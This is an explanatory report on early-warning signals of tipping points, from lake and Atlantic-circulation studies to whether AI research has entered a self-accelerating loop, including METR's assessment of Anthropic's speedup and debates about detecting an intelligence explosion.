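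The researchers tracked chlorophyll, a measure of algae, and calculated the indicators each day from the previous 28 days of data. In July 2009 the recovery rate in the altered lake fell close to zero, the correlation approached 1 and the variance was far above that of the comparison lake. The two lakes' food webs did not become similar until about August 2010, more than a year after these signs appeared. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the transition was already under way when the signs appeared, and that they had created ideal conditions for detection. They changed the lake slowly, sampled it often and had a comparison lake with the same weather.

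### Acting on a warning

An experiment in 2015 tested whether a warning can come early enough to act on. Starting on 1 June, researchers added fertiliser every day to Peter Lake in Michigan, enough to cause a bloom of cyanobacteria (blue-green algae), which are often toxic. They stopped when the indicators crossed limits they had set in advance, which happened on 29 June according to *Time scale of resilience loss* (Batt, Eason and Garmestani, 2019).

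*Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017), from a team led by Michael Pace, reports that algal pigments in Peter Lake quickly fell to about the level of an unfertilised lake. A large bloom developed in a third lake, which was still being fertilised. The University of Virginia, where Pace worked, says the warning came more than two weeks before the bloom. This is the best evidence that critical slowing down can support an alarm threshold that triggers action. But it is a single intervention by people who knew the cause and could stop it the same day, and the team considered it safer to keep excess nutrients out of lakes in the first place.

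Lead times vary widely even in experiments of this kind. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) describes six fertilisation experiments, five of which produced blooms. In all but one case, at least one indicator gave a warning, between 1 and 61 days ahead. Counting a success whenever any indicator gives a warning reduces misses but increases false alarms. If four independent indicators each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 percent.

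### Studying only the collapses

Outside the laboratory, most of the support for these indicators has come from looking back at collapses. Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, in which the correlation rose before every one. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) explain why such a record is not decisive in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*.

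The prosecutor's fallacy gets its name from court cases such as *People v. Collins*, in which a prosecutor argued in effect that a random innocent person had less than one chance in 12 million of matching a description. The jury convicted a man who matched it, and California's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968. A rare match does not make innocence equally unlikely, because several innocent people in a city of millions might match.

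Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations that die out if they fall below a critical size. They kept conditions constant, so no population was approaching a tipping point, but 266 populations eventually collapsed by chance. Just before these collapses, variance and correlation tended to rise more than they did in identical populations that survived.

A population usually drifts back when it strays from its normal level, so one that collapses by chance must have had a quick run of losses. Such a run of changes in the same direction produces high correlation and variance. An analyst who studied only the populations that collapsed would conclude that these indicators worked. A stricter method fits a model of a system approaching a tipping point. It correctly found no approach in any of the 266 cases, though Boettiger and Hastings don't consider it immune to the same bias.

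The yeast and bass experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decided in advance which systems to stress. Even so, a warning that appears before most collapses may still be wrong more often than right. Suppose it appears before 80 percent of collapses and in 20 percent of stable systems, and that one system in 20 is heading for collapse. Among 1,000 systems there will be 40 true warnings and 190 false ones, so about one warning in six is right.

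Unlike ancient climates, beehives are numerous, and many of them survive. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) tested whether signs of slowing distinguish the honeybee colonies that later collapse from those that don't. As the title indicates, the signs did not provide warnings that anyone could act on. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings had already found that detection can be unreliable even when a system behaves exactly as the theory assumes.

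### The dispute over the Atlantic

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, is the largest system to which scientists have applied these methods. It carries warm surface water north, where the water cools, sinks and returns south at depth. The current also carries salt, which makes the northern water denser and helps it sink. If rain and meltwater dilute this water, the current slows, brings less salt and slows further.

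In 2021 the climate scientist Niklas Boers reported early-warning signals in observations of the Atlantic. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) estimated that the collapse would happen around the middle of this century. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, relying on climate models, had considered a full collapse before 2100 unlikely.

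In *Predicting tipping points*, Lohmann (2026) argues against reading the record this way. Both studies used indirect measures of the current's strength, and any given measure may not show critical slowing down. In several climate models, even the volume of water the current carries does not fluctuate more before the current collapses. Researchers who searched a simulated collapse for regions where variability increased found about as many where it decreased. Observations of the real ocean also show both increases and decreases, sometimes close together, so anyone who looks for a warning sign will probably find one somewhere.

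The estimated date also assumes that the current is approaching the simplest kind of tipping point, in which a stable and an unstable state merge. The equation for that case holds only near the threshold. Fitting it to the data gives a date and a margin of error, but Lohmann argues that the margin leaves out the large uncertainty about whether the equation applies. The current might also fail in stages. In one simple model with two northern regions, the flow to one stops while the flow to the other continues, and critical slowing down alone would not show which kind of collapse was coming.

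The theory also assumes that conditions change slowly enough for the system to keep settling, but greenhouse gases are rising quickly compared with the deep ocean's response. Lohmann simulated 10,000 copies of a simple system and moved each one steadily past its threshold. Variance and correlation rose steeply, but long after the threshold, just before the system tipped. The signal was much weaker in any single copy, and weaker still when Lohmann removed an unknown trend from the data, as anyone working with real measurements has to do.

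Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, simulated an AMOC collapse in a full climate model and found that the statistical indicators depended on the period they analysed. They proposed instead monitoring a physical sign, the amount of fresh water the current carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, which reaches a minimum before the collapse. Reconstructions of the present ocean suggest that the real current is heading toward such a collapse.

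*Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) found a loss of stability in the same part of the North Atlantic in both observations and models, consistent with the freshwater measure. But the signals match only when the models have warmed beyond the Paris climate agreement's limits, which the real world had not exceeded. The paper concludes that models overstate the stability of the Atlantic circulation. If so, a collapse could come much earlier than they suggest. In an ocean simulation in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026), the Gulf Stream jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites have recorded a slower northward drift since 1993.

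These results make the concern more credible, but they no longer rest on fluctuations alone. Lohmann calls this a catch-22. Scientists turned to fluctuations to avoid needing a realistic model, but they need one to tell whether a signal comes from critical slowing down and what will follow it. They may also need a very long record. In the climate model used in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014), the indicators gave up to 250 years' warning, after about 550 years of monitoring.

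### Transitions without slowing down

Some transitions give no such sign. In *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) list three ways this can happen. A chance shock can push a system into a different state while the threshold is still distant, conditions can change faster than the system can follow, or an outside event can overwhelm it. The SL-1 reactor accident is an example of the third, because one pull on a control rod used up the whole safety margin.

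In some models, variance and correlation fall as the threshold approaches. This can happen when a change in conditions narrows the range of states from which a system can recover but does not weaken the pull back to normal, so disturbances fade faster. False alarms are also possible, because fluctuations can slow down before a gradual and harmless change. An observer therefore has to know roughly what kind of transition to expect before deciding whether rising variance is a good or bad sign.

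### What might carry over to AI

The idea that critical slowing down applies to AI research is inferred from theory, starting with Burtsev's model, rather than from AI data. In that model, a lead that a company gains by chance fades more slowly as R_AI, the strength of the loop, rises towards 1. With the same illustrative values as before (vσ of 1 per year and a delay of half a year), a lead halves in 1.8 years at a strength of 0.5, in 4.9 years at 0.8 and in about 20 years at 0.95. A laboratory that could measure how long its leads lasted could therefore gauge the loop's strength without estimating research uplift.

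Those times are awkwardly long. Even if research ran four times as fast, a lead at a strength of 0.8 would take more than two years to halve. The loop could strengthen substantially in that time, and the signal would then appear only after the threshold had been crossed, as it did in Lohmann's simulated systems. A sudden breakthrough that raised the loop's strength from well below 1 to well above it would produce no slowing down.

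AI capability also keeps rising, whereas a lake's chlorophyll fluctuates around a normal level, so an analyst would first have to subtract a trend and study the deviations. The choice of trend can create a false warning sign. Suppose an index rises steadily for two years and then twice as fast for two more. A straight line fitted to all four years runs below the data at both ends and above them in the middle. The deviations therefore stay on one side of the line for months at a time, and successive readings look strongly correlated, even though disturbances fade as quickly as before. A more flexible trend would avoid this, but it would also remove the slow fluctuations that the method needs.

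AI development provides few readings. Carpenter and colleagues used 28 daily readings for each estimate, which was enough because the correlation in Peter Lake rose nearly to 1. With 28 readings, a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.16, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 would be indistinguishable from noise. Automatic sensors in the lake took a reading every five minutes, while informative model releases are far rarer than even daily readings and come from different companies using different methods.

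The size of the shocks doesn't stay constant either. Doubling it quadruples the variance, as would a fourfold slowdown in recovery. Companies deliberately change the shocks when they buy a large block of chips, move staff to a new project or hold back a release. The correlation would be a useful check if each shock were brief, but a new data centre speeds up research for years, which also raises the correlation. There is also no equivalent of the comparison lake, because every leading laboratory uses AI in its research and learns from the others.

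An electricity grid is a more suitable technology for this method. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis that found rising variance or correlation before the cascading power failure of 1996 in western North America. Grid operators keep the current's frequency close to a fixed value and measure it continuously, and small changes in demand constantly disturb it. AI research across the whole industry has none of these advantages.

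A single company might do better by creating the disturbance itself. Scheffer and colleagues point out that the most direct test is to disturb a system slightly and time its recovery. The company could give half of its research teams a useful training improvement some months before the rest, track whether their lead shrank, held steady or grew, and repeat the test with each new generation of models. It would have to keep the teams apart, because if the other teams copied the improvement, the lead would disappear and the loop would look weak. The company would also lose the progress that the other teams could have made with the improvement.

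## The case that warnings will be late or ambiguous

Some researchers doubt that anyone will get a clear early warning of a self-accelerating loop in AI research. They accept that companies and outsiders can collect plenty of data, but they argue that the data will fit several accounts of where the research is heading. By the time only one still fits, they say, it may be too late to act.

The fullest statement of this view is *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports that new data may not settle experts' disagreement about AI progress, so it may be hard either to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. The report came out of a closed-door workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts who attended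 came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, and they disagreed sharply. They included Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects much slower progress.

### Four pictures of AI research

The participants repeatedly misunderstood each other because they pictured automation differently. In the explosion picture, AI takes over a growing share of research, raising productivity by perhaps 20 percent at first, then 10-fold, 100-fold and 1,000-fold, and no bottleneck lasts long. In the fizzle picture, AI also takes over the research, but the work yields too little to drive further gains, and capabilities level off.

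The Amdahl's law picture is named after a computer science rule about speeding up only part of a process. If AI does 80 percent of the work instantly and people take as long as before to do the other 20 percent, research goes only five times as fast. In the expanding-pie picture, people keep finding that progress needs new kinds of contributions that AI can't yet make. Research may then go very fast, but people stay central to it.

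All four pictures can look the same early on. Suppose AI makes half of the research work ten times faster. The whole job then takes 55 percent of the time it used to, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. An observer could measure that speedup in any of the four, because they differ in what happens next.

Each side can also explain away evidence that seems to favour the other. At the time of the workshop, AI models were bad at operating a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools that someone would soon fix. The growing share of research tasks that AI can do is also ambiguous. It may speed up the automation of the remaining tasks, or AI may be doing the tasks that are easiest to specify and check first. Similarly, if nobody has hit a serious bottleneck, there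 may be none, or it may come later.

Evidence separates two theories only to the extent that they predict different things. Suppose people who expect an explosion had put the chance of a 1.8-fold speedup by some date at 90 percent, and people who expect a plateau had put it at 80 percent. An observer who thought the two equally likely, and then saw the speedup, should raise their probability of an explosion from 50 to 53 percent.

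The most informative evidence may also come last. Toner and colleagues describe AI research as a ladder that rises from engineering to running experiments, then coming up with ideas, then setting a research strategy. Full automation requires the top rungs, but there may be little data on them until shortly before it arrives. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy. As a partial workaround, they suggest measuring how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs.

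The participants still wanted more measurement. They recommended tracking broad abilities, performance on AI research benchmarks, and signs of automation inside companies. Benchmarks can give early warning because a model gains an ability before people put it to use, but they don't reproduce working conditions. Company records reflect actual work but may lag behind changes in it. For example, a company could stop relying on its human researchers well before its hiring changed.

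Most of those records stay private unless a company chooses to release them. Toner and colleagues suggest that companies could give detailed figures to the government and more general ones to the public, and that the law could protect employees who report activities that are alarming but legal. They also warn that strict reporting duties might backfire, because company lawyers would have more say over information that staff now share informally with officials. Workshop participants broadly agreed that an explosion was possible and that governments and companies should start preparing for one despite doubts about detection.

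### How long a change of pace takes to show

Noise would delay a warning even if everyone agreed on what to look for. As an illustration, take a capability index that has been rising by 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month. An analyst gets one reading a month, and each reading typically misses the true trend by 2 points. One day the pace doubles, adding another 1.25 points a month. The analyst fits a new line through the readings since the change and compares its slope with the old one. The standard error of the new slope, the typical size of its error, is

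standard error = 2 / √(sum of squared distances of the reading dates from their average)

After three months there are four readings, at months 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their average date is 1.5, their squared distances from it add up to 5, and the standard error is 2/√5, or about 0.9 points a month. The extra 1.25 points a month is 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce an increase at least that large about one time in twelve. After six months the same increase is 3.3 standard errors, and chance is a very poor explanation.

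| Months since the change | Pace doubled | Pace up 50% | Pace up 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 2.5 |

The entries are in standard errors. A 30 percent rise takes a year to reach 2.5 standard errors. Better measurement that halves the scatter shortens the wait by only a little over a third.

The example makes detection easier than it would be in practice, because the analyst knows the old pace exactly and knows when it changed. A real analyst would have to search for the date of the change, which creates more opportunities for a false alarm.

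The index can also jump at the point where the trend steepens, since a single unusually good model can raise it without changing the pace. If the analyst could rule out such a jump, the doubling would already stand out by 2.3 standard errors after three months, but that takes more data. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph from METR's assessment of Anthropic. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted the points well, whereas METR's main estimate was a slope 1.9 times as steep.

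### Measures under pressure

The calculation assumes that a point on the index means the same thing over time. That may stop being true once developers know that others judge them by the index, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Developers might tune their models harder to the benchmarks that make up the index. In the example, extra tuning that added 4.5 points over a year would look exactly like a 30 percent speedup.

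Companies can have reasons to overstate or understate how much AI speeds up their research. Toner and colleagues note that companies may share information selectively to attract investment, which favours reporting a large speedup. A safety threshold gives them a reason to report a small one. Anthropic's policy sets such a threshold at the point where AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. In August 2026, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that in the private version of its report, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

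Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so its public wording was defensible. But the same wording could equally have described a speedup of 1.3, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. If outsiders know only that a company has reasons both to overstate and to understate a figure, they can't tell which way to correct it.

### Models that outsiders cannot see

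AI companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, so public data are always somewhat out of date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models from 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months later. If a delay of that length were added to the six months in the example, the public would not have good evidence of a doubled pace until ten months after it began. The index would rise by 25 points in that time, which would have taken 20 months at the earlier pace.

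A constant delay between a company's first use of its models and their public release shifts the public curve of AI progress later without changing its slope, but a growing delay flattens the curve. Suppose a company releases its models three months after it starts using them, and a year later the gap has grown to six months. Over that year, outsiders see only nine months' worth of the company's progress. If the company's research has sped up by a third, the public curve still rises at its old pace.

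Toner and colleagues argue that the more a company's lead depends on automated research, the more it gains from keeping its best model to itself. Public models could therefore become a less reliable guide to progress just as the loop strengthens. Something similar may have happened in 2026. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a one-time jump at Mythos with no change of pace afterwards, but that this reading fails once the company's internal models are included.

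### The record of forecasts

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would advance. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, the people with the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

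| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
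| AI solves a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd had been more bullish than most. He explains that in early 2025 he could see that progress had been faster since 2024, but not whether it would stay that way, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is the ambiguity that the doubters describe, since even a well-informed observer could reasonably be unsure whether an acceleration that had already begun would last.

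Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, took part in the CSET workshop. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) noted that METR's time horizon had been doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. He read this as progress perhaps 50 percent faster than the historical rate. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026, Greenblatt (2026) raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15 percent to a little under 30 percent. Yet according to Mowshowitz, he expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and METR later estimated a speedup of about 2 times for Anthropic.

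The AI Futures Project, which forecasts these developments, was also surprised. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, METR published its assessment, from which the AI Futures Project inferred that AI was speeding up overall progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Under the project's most aggressive model, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4 percent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, even the most bullish of them had put only a 50 percent chance on its arriving before 2029.

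Forecasts have missed in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace *AI 2027* had predicted, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. Todd was also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

Some of the surprise was avoidable. Mowshowitz points out that six weeks before METR's assessment, the published documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had given an estimate of at least 1.5. But this warning came from a company describing its own product, and many experts did not act on it until outsiders had checked it.

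### What defenders of early detection can answer

Failing to forecast an acceleration in AI progress is different from failing to detect one, because detection only requires noticing that progress has sped up, not predicting its pace in advance. METR noticed the acceleration after eleven weeks with access to internal data, and the AI Futures Project revised its dates within five days of the assessment.

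Late detection can still be useful, because the changes that take longest to detect also have the slowest effects. In the example, a 30 percent speedup takes a year to show up clearly, but by then the index is only 4.5 points ahead of its old trend, or less than four months of progress at the old rate. Late detection is much less useful if the speedup keeps growing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. A six-month delay would use up half of that time. There might be more time outside the laboratories. Some of CSET's participants thought an AI good at AI research would need new data and slow trial and error before it could do much in other fields.

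Several weak indicators combined can also give stronger evidence than one. Suppose that after three months, a doubling shows up in each of three measures at 1.4 standard errors. If their errors are independent, it shows up in their average at 2.4 standard errors, which a single measure would need nearly five months to reach. Averaging also avoids the extra false alarms that would come from reacting whenever any one indicator crosses its limit.

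Independent measures are hard to find, however. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, three measures together reach only 1.7, and adding more could never bring the figure above 2. The methods Lifland and colleagues used in their November update appeared to agree broadly, giving dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, but they shared some inputs. More than one relied on METR's estimate, and two used the same self-reported figures for how much AI speeds up Anthropic's staff.

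Direct measurement does not require waiting for a trend. METR's randomised comparison of two Claude models took eight hours of working time per person, and a company could repeat it with each new model. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) says companies probably also measure their own algorithmic progress every few months, and asks them to publish the results. These results could mislead if an improvement helps large training runs more than small ones. In one of Davidson's invented examples, an improvement makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. Part of the apparent progress in algorithms may then come from bigger training runs, and that part would stop if hardware stopped growing. He thinks frequent measurement keeps this error small.

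A direct measurement describes the loop as it is now, but much of the disagreement at the workshop was about bottlenecks that AI might meet later. For evidence about those, one indicator from the workshop is a record, kept by a company, of what its researchers spend their time on as AI takes over their old tasks. If they keep moving to new kinds of work that AI can't do, the expanding-pie picture gains support. If the same few tasks stay with people year after year, the Amdahl's law picture looks more likely. If people's share of the work shrinks towards nothing, only the explosion and the fizzle remain, and which one happens would depend on the returns to research.

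## Whether AI progress has sped up and whether AI is the cause

AI capabilities have advanced faster since 2024, at least in programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can grade. Epoch AI found this in public data from the whole industry, and METR found a speedup inside Anthropic that began in late 2025. Neither result establishes a feedback loop, which requires AI itself to be a cause of the speedup.

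### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI published its comparison in April 2026, using four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a measure it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, it fitted eight curves giving the score as a function of time in years.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
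|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant for each kind of model |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break between them | Constant, with at most one change |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
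| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises, at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Reasoning models, which first came out in 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer.

A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI scored each curve on how well it forecast later models. It fitted the curves to models released up to a certain date, measured their errors over the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. Suppose an index reads 100, 105, 110, 115, 120 and 130 at half-yearly intervals. A straight line fitted to all six readings forecasts 133 for the next one, and a line through the last two forecasts 140. If the next reading is 140, the speed-up was real and the line fitted to all six misses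 by 7. If it is 134, the jump to 130 was mostly a fluke and the line through the last two misses by 6.

On three of the four measures, separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, there was no acceleration, and a single straight line forecast best. Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, partly because a company that releases models more often can appear to be progressing faster, and its main conclusions held for every version.

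The speedup looks more like the result of a change in method than of a feedback loop. Within a few months, companies expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and let their models use more computing power on each answer. Epoch AI could not separate the effects of these two changes, but neither change requires AI to have done the research.

The shape of the curve also suggests that there is no loop above its threshold. A straight line on the ECI already corresponds to exponential growth, so such a loop would keep bending the line upwards. The reasoning split has a single break with a straight line on either side. However, several curves that keep bending forecast almost as well as the split on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate, and its data don't rule out a loop.

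The speedup was also uneven, with three measures accelerating while WeirdML showed no acceleration. The three consist largely of programming and mathematics, and reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not targeted. That would explain the different result, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models and could have missed a change in the trend.

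### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied a single company, Anthropic, with access that outsiders had not had before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

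METR worked from records and did not test the unreleased models itself. Brinsa singles out the date a model became available to most of Anthropic's employees as an especially useful record. With these dates, METR could place models Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

The main measurement was the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). In one year, Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks as in the previous two.

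That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on what the analyst assumes about how task difficulty is distributed. The farther apart the hardest tasks are assumed to lie on the scale, the more points a model gains by solving them. If the part of the scale that models have crossed since October 2025 were compressed to 60 percent of its length, a speedup of 1.9 would become 1.1. When METR varied such assumptions, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

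The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later speedup and put the true figure nearer 1.4. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.9 is the better estimate for Anthropic.

| Estimate | Speedup |
|---|---|
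| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR based its overall judgement partly on evidence which Anthropic did not let it publish, and its team was not unanimous. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to messier work.

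### A jump at Mythos or a steeper line

Much of the argument about the AECI concerns one model. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above the company's old trend, or about five months of progress at the old pace. Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and scored only 1 point above that trend, so this looked like a single jump. Anthropic's own early estimates of the new slope also varied widely depending on where it placed the break. Progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the break was at Opus 4.5, and by 4.28 if it was one model later, at Opus 4.6.

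A one-time jump in an index can look like a lasting speedup when there are few later readings. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, except for a single 6-point jump halfway through one year. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced readings from that year has a slope of 24, so progress seems to have sped up by a factor of 1.6. A line fitted to that year and the next has a slope of about 18, so the apparent speedup shrinks to a factor of 1.2, which would not happen if the pace had really changed.

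Mowshowitz notes that the estimate at Anthropic was about 1.7 in the documentation for a Haiku model, and that adding newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. This increase is good evidence against a one-time jump.

There are few new data points, though. dprkay noticed that two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones and took them to be different versions of the same underlying models, which would make them less informative than separate models. dprkay fitted a jump followed by a steeper line and found that the new slope was 1.63 times the old, or 1.69 times if Mythos took ten weeks to start speeding up research.

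Taken alone, the Opus models improved even faster, by nearly 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. Opus can't keep improving faster than Mythos for long without overtaking it. dprkay suggests that Anthropic was using the larger Mythos models to train the smaller Opus models, a technique called distillation. If so, part of the rise in the public Opus scores comes from catching up to Mythos, and that part would fade even if the pace of research didn't change.

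Taken together, the fits make it likely that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks sped up by a factor of between 1.4 and 2. dprkay guesses that the factor was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. The 80 percent is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80 percent of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. If progress were only 1.3 times as fast and AI had caused half of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.15 times its old level, which is close to what some forecasters had expected for the year.

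METR thinks AI's share of the acceleration changed over time, and that other factors probably mattered a great deal when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is consistent with this. The company interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and attributed those gains to human research done without significant help from the weaker AI models of the time.

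Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

Hiring can explain a faster pace only if staff numbers grew faster than before, because the old trend already included ordinary hiring. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities was growing by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year. New recruits would also have needed time to become as useful as their colleagues.

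Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further than METR. According to Chan and Huamani, he wrote in September that recursive self-improvement had been the main driver of advances in AI. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". By that account, AI at Anthropic in 2026 was mostly helping people do research faster.

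### Reinforcement learning arriving late

After METR's assessment came out, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that Anthropic's curve could look much the same even if AI had not contributed at all. The industry's ECI frontier roughly doubled its pace in 2024, but a breakdown by company shows that the acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models kept their old pace that year and sped up in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. That change is visible in public scores.

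Each company therefore sped up once, and the frontier did not double its pace a second time, as it would have if a second cause had added to the first. In 2024 nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, because the agents were not yet good enough. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration should have a different cause, when the company may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

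This would also help explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 with all developers included. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it includes about a year when OpenAI was already on its steeper line. If the recent slope is 29 points a year in both analyses, a speedup of 1.9 implies an earlier slope of 15 for Anthropic, and a speedup of 1.4 implies 21 for the industry. The industry would have sped up less because its leading company had already adopted the method.

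METR could check this because Anthropic gave it data on reinforcement learning and on the computing power used in each area of training. METR still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, which is some evidence that AI is the cause. But a reader with only the published scores can't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, and METR itself partly agrees with it, since it thinks other factors dominated in late 2025.

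### Training compute and experimental compute

Anthropic's training compute had not started growing faster, so METR was confident that more computing power, the usual explanation when AI models improve faster, was not the explanation here.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to algorithmic progress. He reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outside estimates of training compute have typically been too high. When Mythos Preview appeared, Ryan Greenblatt speculated that it had taken about 10^27 operations. Since Kaplan's figure covers only most of the models, one could still have been very large, but progress in general is harder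 to attribute to bigger training runs.

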